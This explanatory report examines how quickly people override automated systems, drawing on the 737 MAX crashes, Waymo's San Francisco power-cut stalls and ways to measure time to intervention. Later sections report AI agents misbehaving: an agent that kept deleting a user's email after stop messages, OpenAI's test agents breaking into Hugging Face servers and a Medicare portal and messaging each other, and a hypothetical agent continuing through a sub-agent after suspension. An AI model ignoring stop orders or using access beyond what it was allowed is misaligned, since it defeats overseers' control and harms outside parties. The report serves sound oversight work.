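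People may retain a fixed procedure longer than they retain general reasoning skills. In anaesthesia, Boet, Borges and colleagues (2011) found that doctors retained a complex procedure for at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. The steps of such a procedure are known in advance, whereas someone diagnosing an unfamiliar fault has to work out what to do.

What people practise also matters. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps their instrument reading sharp, because the flight director still works out what to do. Similarly, the wholesaler's supervisor would have to match payments to suppliers herself, because she would gain little from typing in payments that the agent had already matched.

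Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on any of the three faults than those who had not. This may be because airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn those cases rather than how to approach a new one. A simulator can easily vary the faults, and Casner and colleagues point to good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain reasoning skills. Simulators also give immediate feedback, while a doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out.

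Van de Sande and colleagues responded to the Polish study by recommending scheduled periods without AI, in routine work or in simulation. But the Polish doctors were already doing 47 per cent of the examinations in the later period without AI. The study gives no reason to schedule such periods unless the doctors' decline was real, and in that case working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated and did not decline, so the evidence on whether alternating prevents decline is mixed.

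Rotation has another drawback for someone who supervises an agent. A person who returns after a week on other work may be fresher but won't know what the agent has been doing, so the organisation would need a handover between supervisors. Airline crews have a practice of checking some of the computer's results with a rough calculation of their own, such as where to begin the descent, which helps them keep track of the flight as well as maintain their skills.

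Nobody has established how many hours of practice a supervisor of AI agents needs. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. For now, an organisation has to choose an interval and run drills to find out whether its people can still do the work.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Practice takes time, and some skills may not be worth it. Van de Sande and colleagues use the term "skill reallocation" for people shifting their attention to the rest of a job when a tool reliably takes over part of it. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel surface. The researchers consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They compare it to the use of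 calculators and autopilots, but the autopilot comparison is not reassuring given the results from the 747 simulator.

The case for letting manual skills lapse is stronger when the system can stop in a safe state. If a driverless car can pull over and wait, its remote operator doesn't need the reflexes to steer it round an obstacle. Likewise, nobody needs to be able to enter forty payments in ten minutes if the wholesaler's agent can freeze them without causing harm. The organisation could then use that training time for something else.

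This works only if the system has a safe state, and an aircraft in flight cannot pull over as a car can. The system must also reach that state when it should. The agent that confused two suppliers would not have frozen the queue by itself, so a person would still have had to recognise the error. A safe state also has a time limit, because the suppliers eventually need their money, and someone has to work out which payments were wrong before they resume.

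A safe state therefore mostly reduces the need for speed and fine control, which pilots keep fairly well without much practice. It helps less with diagnosis, a skill they lose sooner. If the wholesaler has time for only one afternoon of practice a month, its supervisor should probably use it to look for errors in old payment runs.

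## Incident investigations: where the delay arose

Tests of manual skill show how well people perform once they have taken over, but not whether they would take over in time. Investigators of real incidents can often work out which step between the fault and its correction used up the available time, because flight recorder data, call logs and text messages are timestamped. In the incidents below, the delay arose at different steps: noticing that anything was wrong, understanding the fault, reaching a free person, and getting the machine to carry out a command.

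### The Boeing 737 MAX and the immediate response

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from one sensor set off MCAS, an automatic function that tilts the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse each movement with switches on the control wheel, but as long as the false reading lasted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop MCAS permanently, they had to disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cut-out switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

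The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's safety assessment in September 2019. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On that basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training.

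Under the US flight-test guide, the pilot waits four seconds before correcting a malfunction. This includes three seconds of reaction time, a figure that Sherry and Bashatah trace to a 1968 circular on autopilots. The wait is meant to make the test realistic by giving the aircraft time to stray before anyone corrects it. A later edition of the circular allows three seconds to recognise a failure in climb, cruise and descent, one second on approach, and none in the last part of the landing, when the pilot is assumed to be watching closely.

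The NTSB doesn't mention the three seconds. It quotes another passage of the flight-test guide, which assumes "immediate action" but gives no number, so the three seconds shouldn't be read as a limit Boeing set for MCAS. Both passages still assume that the pilot will quickly see what is wrong.

The Ethiopian captain responded fairly quickly. The first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and he began to counter it with the switches on the control wheel about three seconds after it ended. His response therefore took about twelve seconds, compared with four for the test pilot, although he may have pulled on the control column sooner. After a second automatic movement, the crew discussed the cut-out switches and, judging by the flight recorder, used them.

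The crew had found the right action but could not complete it. By then the stabiliser was so far out of position that the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief movements of the electric motor, so somebody had probably reconnected it. The recorder does not show why, but relief from the heavy controls is a plausible reason. Five seconds after those movements, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

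The Lion Air pilots responded even more often. They countered more than 20 automatic movements in six minutes, roughly one every 18 seconds, until their corrections failed to offset the last few. Their response times would have looked excellent, but they kept correcting the effect of the fault, and nothing in the recorded data suggests that they had identified its cause.

The cause was hard to identify because the false sensor reading did more than start MCAS. It also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing's engineers left out these other effects when they assessed pilots' responses in a simulator, where they only moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The test pilots therefore had to recognise just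 one of the several problems that pilots faced in the air, each of which had its own checklist.

A different Lion Air crew had dealt with the same fault in the same aircraft on the flight before the crash. These pilots also countered several automatic movements before they noticed the pattern. The captain used the cut-out switches, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched the motor off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. This is good evidence that a crew could handle the fault, but it gives little support to Boeing's assumption, because the pilots had to counter the movements several times and test the motor to diagnose the fault. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights did not match what Boeing had assumed.

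Pilots received better instructions between the two crashes. On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them in that position for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew used the right switches. Instructions can help people understand a fault faster, but these pilots still had to recover an aircraft that was badly out of balance.

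The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The main one was that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately to a failure should consider every alert that failure could set off. The board also wanted cockpit systems to show pilots which action comes first when several alerts appear together. It cited the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where a run of failure messages had kept the crew from diagnosing a blocked speed sensor, so the problem was not limited to Boeing. The board worked from preliminary accident reports, and its conclusions about the pilots' thinking are less firm than those about what Boeing left out of the tests.

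### Crashes that no braking could have prevented

Sometimes the time window is too short for any driver to act. The seven unavoidable rear-end crashes mentioned earlier come from 48 car crashes that Sherry and Bashatah took from a US government database. In those seven, the driver would have had to brake at more than 0.7 g, which they treat as unachievable. At 0.7 g, a car travelling at 100 km/h takes about four seconds and 56 metres to stop. In the other three rear-end crashes with usable data, harder braking would have been enough.

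If this result holds up, training would not have helped those seven drivers once the hazard had appeared, and they would have needed an earlier warning or a lower speed. But the series is unfinished, and with only ten crashes, the 95 per cent interval for the share that braking could not have prevented runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. Drivers can also sometimes change lanes instead of braking. In the one crash described in detail, the only automation listed as active was a collision warning, so that driver was presumably driving the car rather than supervising automation.

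The excluded cases may matter more than the sample size. Thirteen of the 48 crashes had no usable data, in some cases because the driver never intervened. The analysis of response times therefore leaves out the crashes with the worst supervision. Sherry and Bashatah don't say how many of the thirteen drivers never intervened, but if most of them didn't, that is at least seven of the 48.

### Waymo's remote staff in the San Francisco power cut

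In San Francisco, the delay arose while driverless taxis waited for remote workers to answer their requests for help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo had designed its taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a taxi sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and it stays where it is until somebody replies.

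Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, gives the company's first explanation. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed replies. The connection did not cause the delay. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a message between a car and a remote worker typically takes 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 when the worker is abroad.

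The company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they support about 3,000 cars, or about 43 per worker. That staffing level can be more than enough on an ordinary day but far too low when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, as the earlier queue calculation showed.

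Together, three records show the course of the evening. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. The city answered two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on emergency dispatch records. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

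| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
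| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives most of its reports of obstructions |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

How long Waymo took to intervene depends on when the fault is taken to have begun. The company suspended its service 55 minutes after the surge in requests, and three hours and 35 minutes after the fire crew's encounter at the substation. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours, but the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March that problems began "almost immediately", as quoted in The Voice of San Francisco. Both may be right, because a car can be in the way of a fire engine without causing concern in the fleet's statistics.

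Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once either, and the city's reports peaked after the order to stop taking passengers. Waymo told the hearing that it had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. A car already waiting at a junction also stays there until somebody answers its request for help or comes to retrieve it.

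The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher was still on hold about a car blocking the way to a fire on Grant Avenue. The mayor had texted the chief executive seven minutes earlier about what seems to have been the same fire.

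Waymo had in effect treated a stopped car as a safe state. That was probably true for the car's passengers and the traffic crossing in front of it, but the harm to a patient in an ambulance behind it grew with every minute. Pulling over out of the traffic would have been safer, and Waymo did direct its cars to do that later in the evening.

There had been warnings, including an emergency on 8 June 2025 in which, according to the SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text. However, Waymo had seen its confirmation rule work in smaller outages. It had introduced the rule as a precaution when its fleet was at an early stage. Because the rule makes cars request confirmation from a person whenever they are unsure, each car added to the fleet creates more work for the people who respond.

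Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so that staff can respond to the outage as a whole. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company has also given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency.

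Marking the region is probably the most effective of these changes. It replaces hundreds of small human decisions with one large one, which shortens the queue by removing requests. However, cars now proceed without confirmation in situations where they would previously have requested it. Waymo's filing gives no test results for the new arrangement, so it is hard to tell how much safety the confirmations had added.

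The remedy also applies only to dark traffic lights. An earthquake, a flood or a large crowd could make many cars request help for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor called for statewide standards in July 2026 after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. Fleet-wide trouble had continued despite better handling of power cuts, though this does not show that the December changes failed.

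### An agent that carried on after stop messages

A researcher at Meta completed every human step of an override and still could not stop her AI agent from deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. She noticed the deletions, decided to stop them and sent the agent messages telling it to stop, but it continued deleting.

The failure came at the last step, when the order should have taken effect. Someone who measured only the time from the first wrong deletion to her first stop message would have recorded a successful intervention, even though the intervention latency had not ended.

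Typing "stop" into a conversation works differently from pressing a pause button, though the two can feel alike to the user. The agent receives the message as more text and has to act on it, whereas withdrawing its access to the mailbox works whether or not it cooperates. The wholesaler's supervisor had to wait five minutes for a batch to finish, but after that her queue was frozen. A user who depends on the agent's cooperation can't be sure it will stop, and when it is deleting messages, even a short wait means losing more of them.

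We can't infer from this single case how often agents carry on after a stop message, but it shows why a user should find out beforehand which kind of stop she has. She can test this easily by giving the agent a long, harmless task, sending a stop message halfway through and checking whether the work has ended. The technical remedies belong in the control plane, where an order to stop doesn't depend on the agent reading it.

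### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff did not know what the agents were doing, so they could not try to stop them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator rights over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

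Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the company had reported the matter to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.

Neither did OpenAI. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether it had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack within its own systems, linked it to the tests its agents had been running and began revoking the credentials involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.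 OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

OpenAI took its first recorded countermeasure eight days after the intrusion began. The victim's actions had ended the harm after about two days, so for OpenAI this was a missed intervention, not merely a slow one. Almost all of the delay occurred before anyone at OpenAI noticed the attack. Its staff identified it on 19 July and began revoking credentials the same day.

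Occasional checks of the agents' activity would not have been reliable. If the supervisor had 13 hours before the agents controlled the servers, a daily review at a random time would have had only a 54 per cent chance of falling within that window. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the intrusion, decide what to do and stop the agents in the time left. Supervising such agents requires continuous monitoring, or an automatic stop that doesn't wait for a reviewer.

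OpenAI's incident report groups the company's planned changes under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Containment and alignment are meant to make such an intrusion less likely. Monitoring is the one that bears on the eight days, because better incident response can't help until somebody has noticed an incident.

Outsiders have examined the intrusion more closely than the delay. OpenAI commissioned a 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the following six days, when OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account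 of why it took so long to find out.

OpenAI took even longer to learn that on 18 June its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The company found out in August and reported the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster during a test in July 2026. It stopped the agents' runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detection. The people in charge evidently had the means to do both, and they acted without a long debate.

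The institute's one hour should not be compared with OpenAI's eight days, because the hour starts at detection and the eight days start with the intrusion. Measured from detection, OpenAI also responded within a day. To compare how well the two supervised their agents, we would need to know how long the behaviour in the institute's test went on before anyone detected it. The institute's speed cannot be explained only by testers expecting trouble, because OpenAI's agents were also being tested.

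### Overrides that nobody writes up

Investigators usually start from an incident that caused harm, so they mostly see overrides that failed. Suppose the supervisors at one company face 1,000 faults a year and stop 99 per cent of them, while those at another face 20 and stop half. Each company has ten failures to investigate, and someone who read only the incident reports would think the two groups of supervisors equally good.

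The Lion Air flight before the crash shows how a successful override can go unreported. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the automatic stabiliser movements or the switches that had stopped them, although a later crew would most have needed to know about the switches. Investigators could reconstruct the override because the aircraft crashed on its next flight and its recorder held data from both flights. If a mechanic had replaced the sensor overnight, the only record of the episode might have been a note about faulty displays.

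Companies that supervise machines remotely are better placed to measure how often people respond in time, because their systems log successes as well as failures. Waymo must have a record of every confirmation request and of when somebody answered it. It could use these logs to calculate how often its staff replied in time, both on an ordinary day and during the power cut. Outsiders cannot calculate this from what companies have disclosed. Axios reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff intervene.

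Even the number of failures can be hard to obtain. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo admitted only to a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles at a conference with the regulator on 9 January. Three weeks later it disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. According to the SFCTA, Waymo still declined at the March hearing to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote worker.

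The available figures are hard to interpret. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary traffic, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. The city could identify only 42 reported incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. Its staff were busy with the emergency, and the SFMTA believes they recorded far fewer obstructions than there were. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had documented at least four. The number of overrides that were needed but came too late is somewhere between 42 and 1,593, a range too wide to be very useful.

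Hindsight distorts the times as well as the counts. An investigator already knows which signal mattered, but the people involved first had to pick it out from the others. The time they spent on wrong explanations looks wasted afterwards or is missing from the account, so the decision seems to have needed less time than it did. Anyone who reads about the 737 MAX accidents today knows to look at the stabiliser, but the pilots had a shaking control column and two sets of instruments that disagreed, and for all they knew the airspeed was the urgent problem.

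The same consideration applies to Waymo's 55 minutes. The power company's estimates for restoring service proved too optimistic, so at five o'clock a sensible manager could have expected the lights to come back soon. Suspending a taxi service on a busy Saturday before Christmas would have seemed an overreaction. It is still fair to criticise Waymo for lacking an alert that would have shown the surge, but less fair to count every minute after five as indecision.

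When designing systems, engineers use incident reports to estimate how long people need to intervene. If they go by the time a decision seems to require once the answer is known, they will allow too little. They would get a better estimate by putting other crews in a simulator with all the original alarms, not telling them which one matters, and timing their response.

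## How organisations measure time to intervention

Incident reports leave out most successful overrides, so an organisation that relies on overrides has to time them itself, during normal operation as well as during incidents. It can use the response-time measures that software and security teams use for incidents, but those measures start and stop at different points.

### Four clocks

In the wholesaler's case, the fault began at 10:00, the yellow line appeared at 10:04, the supervisor saw it at 10:31, and the queue froze at 10:49. Suppose the right suppliers were paid by 14:00.

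| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The fault begins | Someone notices it | 31 minutes |
| Time to acknowledge | The alert appears | A person confirms having seen it | 27 minutes |
| Time to contain | The fault begins | The harm stops growing | 49 minutes |
| Time to recover | The fault begins | Normal work is restored | 4 hours |

Some organisations use different start and stop points. Splunk's *SOC Metrics* defines mean time to detect as the average time a security team takes to detect an incident. A company that instead counted the yellow line as detection would report a detection time of four minutes, although nobody had looked at the line. Starting the containment clock when the supervisor noticed the problem would give 18 minutes instead of 49.

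The best-known figure, MTTR, is the least clear, because the R can stand for repair, resolve or recover. According to Datadog's *What Is MTTR?*, timing may start when a monitor detects the problem, when an alert goes out or when a user complains. It may stop when the team limits the damage, closes the incident or fixes the cause.

GitLab's *Incident Metrics* shows how much a company has to specify to measure its response time. GitLab, which hosts software projects, starts the clock when an incident begins to affect customers and stops it when the team has limited the effects. If nobody recorded the start, GitLab uses the time someone declared the incident, which will usually make the response look faster. Its "MTTR" is a median rather than a mean, covers the last 30 days, and includes only incidents with a recorded resolution time.

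That last rule does little harm at GitLab, because a broken website stays broken until somebody fixes it, so nearly every incident eventually gets a time. But a missed intervention may never get one. For example, if the supervisor overlooks a wrong payment, they can no longer stop it once the bank releases the money at eleven.

Mean time to intervention has no agreed definition. A usable one is the average time from the start of a fault until the right human action takes effect, counting only faults where this happened within the time window. The organisation should always report this average with the number of faults that needed an intervention and the number missed. Pausing the wrong agent counts as a miss. If nobody can establish when a fault began, it is better to list it separately than to time it from the alert.

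### An average that improves while misses double

Suppose the wholesaler plants ten harmless payment errors each quarter and allows ten minutes to stop each one. In the first quarter the supervisor stops eight, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 minutes, and misses two. In the second quarter she stops six, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 minutes, and misses four. Her mean time to intervention, calculated only from the errors she stopped, has fallen from three minutes to two, although she missed twice as many errors.

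Her average time to intervention fell because it no longer included the slow interventions. The errors that took her four minutes or more to catch in the first quarter were presumably the hard ones, and she seems to have stopped catching errors like these in the second. A manager with a target for mean time to intervention would mistake this for better performance.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter |
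|---|---|---|
| Mean of completed interventions | 3 min | 2 min |
| Median of all ten, misses counted as over 10 min | 3.5 min | 3 min |
| 80th percentile of all ten | 6 min | Over 10 min |
| Mean of all ten, misses counted as 10 min | 4.4 min | 5.2 min |
| Stopped within the window | 80% | 60% |

The median improves too, even with the misses included, because it depends only on the middle of the list. *Incident response metrics*, a guide from Rootly, which sells incident software, recommends publishing the median and the 90th percentile alongside the mean. For overrides, the 90th percentile is more useful than the median, but only if the misses stay in the list. Among completed interventions alone, the slowest time fell from six minutes to three.

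The share of errors stopped within the window is the simplest repair and comes closest to measuring override reliability. GitLab has a similar measure, with a target of limiting more than 80 per cent of its most serious incidents within 30 minutes. However, the share doesn't show how close to the deadline the errors were stopped. A supervisor who stops eight of ten errors after nine minutes each has the same 80 per cent share as one who stops them after two, but has far less time to spare if the next fault develops faster.

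A survival curve shows both how quickly people intervene and how often they fail to. Medical researchers use these curves to plot the share of patients still alive over time, and here the curve plots the share of faults that nobody has stopped yet. After three minutes, five faults were still open in the first quarter and four in the second, so the second quarter looks better at that point. After six minutes, two were still open in the first quarter and four in the second. Both curves then stay level, at a height equal to the share of missed interventions.

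Survival curves can also use drills that ended early. Suppose one of the two errors missed in the first quarter had been a drill that the manager cancelled after four and a half minutes because a real problem came up. Nobody knows whether the supervisor would have caught it. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts the drill for as long as it ran:

share still open at time t = Π (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

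The product runs over every time up to t at which someone intervened. For each of these times, nᵢ is the number of faults still open and under observation just before it, and dᵢ is the number stopped at that moment. After four minutes the share of faults still open is 40 per cent, as before. The cancellation leaves three faults under observation, so the interventions at five and six minutes reduce the share to 0.4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 13 per cent. Counting the cancelled drill as a miss would give 20 per cent, and discarding it would give 11 per cent. The estimate assumes that cancelled drills resemble the others, and would be too favourable if the manager tended to cancel when the supervisor was already overloaded.

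### Too few incidents for an average

Even a well-defined average gives little information when it is based on few incidents. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, showed this with a simulation. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large online services running.

Davidovič took real incident durations from three companies, split them at random into two groups, and shortened every duration in one group to simulate the effect of a tool that worked. He compared the two groups' averages and repeated the procedure many times. The cut was 10 per cent, according to *Measuring Incident Duration*, a later analysis that repeats the exercise with artificial data.

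Arnott's *What are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes a passage about a simulation in which a tool shortened incidents in every run. The average incident length still rose in 38 per cent of runs for one company, 40 per cent for another and 20 per cent for the third. The third company had by far the most incidents, with 609 in 2019 against 173 and 103 for the other two (Nash, 2022, slides). In her talk *Rethinking Reliability* (2022), Nash reports repeating the simulation with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. She also shortened the incidents, and the average still rose in about a third of her runs.

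Averages can mislead because incident durations have a long tail, so one very long incident can outweigh dozens of short ones. Nash mentions a company whose average for one quarter looked terrible because an update to some logs, which nobody was worried about, took 116 hours.

*Measuring Incident Duration* estimates how many incidents a company would need to detect a change in how long they last. Its artificial incidents had a median duration of 70 minutes, and one in twenty lasted more than nine hours. With 100 incidents before a 10 per cent improvement and 100 after it, a statistical test detected the change in only 8 per cent of trials. Detecting it in 96 per cent of trials took 4,000 incidents before and 4,000 after, or about 80 years of data for a company with 100 incidents a year. When durations were halved, 100 incidents before and 100 after were enough to detect the change in 98 per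 cent of trials.

This test compared geometric means, which give less weight to extreme values than ordinary averages do. Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile also work poorly with few incidents, so switching to a percentile doesn't solve the problem. In the wholesaler's example, the 80th percentile depends on a single response.

Ten planted errors per quarter are also too few to establish that the supervisor got worse. If her chance of missing an error had stayed the same, at least four of the six misses would still have fallen in the second quarter about 31 per cent of the time. The wholesaler would need about 80 planted errors per quarter to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise in misses from 20 to 40 per cent. It should still treat a change from two misses to four as a reason to look at what she missed.

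Planted errors have one statistical advantage over real incidents. Real incidents differ in kind, so their durations vary widely, but a company can plant many errors of one kind and similar difficulty. The number of cases needed grows with the square of the spread. If response times to planted errors had the narrow spread that Chang suggests for long tasks at nuclear plants, each side of the comparison would need about 450 cases instead of 4,000.

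Nash argues that organisations should stop relying on such averages and study their incidents in detail. *Measuring Incident Duration* disagrees in part, arguing that durations are informative when the samples are large, as in comparisons across many companies. For overrides, Nash's case is strengthened by her finding that the 7,000 incidents showed no meaningful link between an incident's duration and its severity. A time to intervention means little unless the time available to intervene is also known, because five minutes may be excellent for one fault and far too late for another.

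### Planting errors to see who catches them

Organisations can measure time to intervention by planting an error, because they then know when the error began and that someone needed to intervene. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a version of this test for people who take advice from AI. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes the AI's output worse and watches whether the user still follows it.

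In one example, medical students use a language model to diagnose patients. The model normally attributes a certain heart sound to a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. When given a hidden instruction to mislead, it attributes the sound to a narrowed valve and gives a plausible explanation. A student who reports the mistake passes. If a student doesn't report it, the investigator stops them before the advice reaches a patient.

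The investigator first has to choose an error that is neither obvious nor trivial, then decide how realistic the drill can safely be. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most accurate result, but in a hospital it might coincide with an emergency. Hunter and colleagues suggest timing drills to avoid emergencies or letting some doctors suspend them, and for nuclear command they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Afterwards, the investigator checks for harm, explains the drill to the user and, if necessary, arranges training.

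The paper defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A failed drill alone doesn't show over-reliance, because a student who never learned to tell the two heart conditions apart would also have failed without the AI. That student needs teaching more than a warning about trust. To tell over-reliance from lack of knowledge, the investigator would have to give the same students similar cases without AI. The paper proposes the method and illustrates it with invented cases, so it doesn't show that drills reduce mistakes.

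The wholesaler could adapt the idea by inserting a payment with altered bank details and setting the bank connection to reject it whatever the supervisor does. The drill would then time her response without risking the money.

Airports have long used a similar method, called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The machine reveals that the threat was fictitious if the screener raises the alarm, and reports a miss if the screener clears the bag. This gives the airport a detection rate for each screener, based on far more threats than passengers would bring.

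That abundance also makes the results hard to interpret. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that imitated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything apparently decide sooner that nothing is there.

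A company that plants errors makes them more common. If the wholesaler has two real faults a year and plants forty, its supervisor encounters errors 21 times as often as she would without the tests. She may well catch more real faults as a result, which is a good reason to plant errors. But the company is measuring her detection rate while she is tested regularly, and it can't assume that the rate would last if the tests stopped.

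Planted errors also help a company estimate how many real errors there were. Suppose the supervisor catches 60 per cent of the planted errors and stops twelve real ones in a year. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20, and she missed eight. If they are harder to spot and she catches only 40 per cent, there were about 30, and she missed 18. The wholesaler can check which estimate is closer by having someone else review a random sample of the payments she approved.

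### Testing the records and the stop order

Some drills test the things a supervisor depends on rather than her attention. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, proposes a proof drill in which a team picks one recent case that an AI system influenced and tries to reconstruct it from the records within a fixed time. The article suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

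The resulting file should contain the input, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times. It should also identify the AI system's version and settings at the time, the sources it relied on, and the person responsible for reviewing the case. If the team can't assemble all of this, the organisation should assign someone to fix whatever prevented it and then repeat the drill.

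A proof drill shows whether the organisation could work out how quickly someone intervened. To calculate the supervisor's 49 minutes, the wholesaler needs to know when the agent first confused the suppliers and when the last payment stopped, and a log of approvals contains neither time. The calculation also becomes unreliable if the dashboard and the bank use clocks that disagree by several minutes.

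The last step before an override takes effect needs a separate test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to its systems and stopped acting. The article recommends running the drill on teams of agents as well as on individual ones. It cites OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which were meant to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

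Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes how an internet provider could run such a drill. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a supplier notice and an account update that wait in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks whether the queued actions stopped, whether the agent's credentials still work, whether tasks it had passed to other agents ended, and whether the logs recorded all this.

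These checks have to be independent of the screen where the employee gave the order. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military case in which an operator suspends an agent that redirects shipments, and the interface confirms the order. A second agent, which had been given work by the first, keeps redirecting shipments through another service. An organisation that measured only up to the confirmation would record an intervention within seconds, even though shipments were still being redirected.

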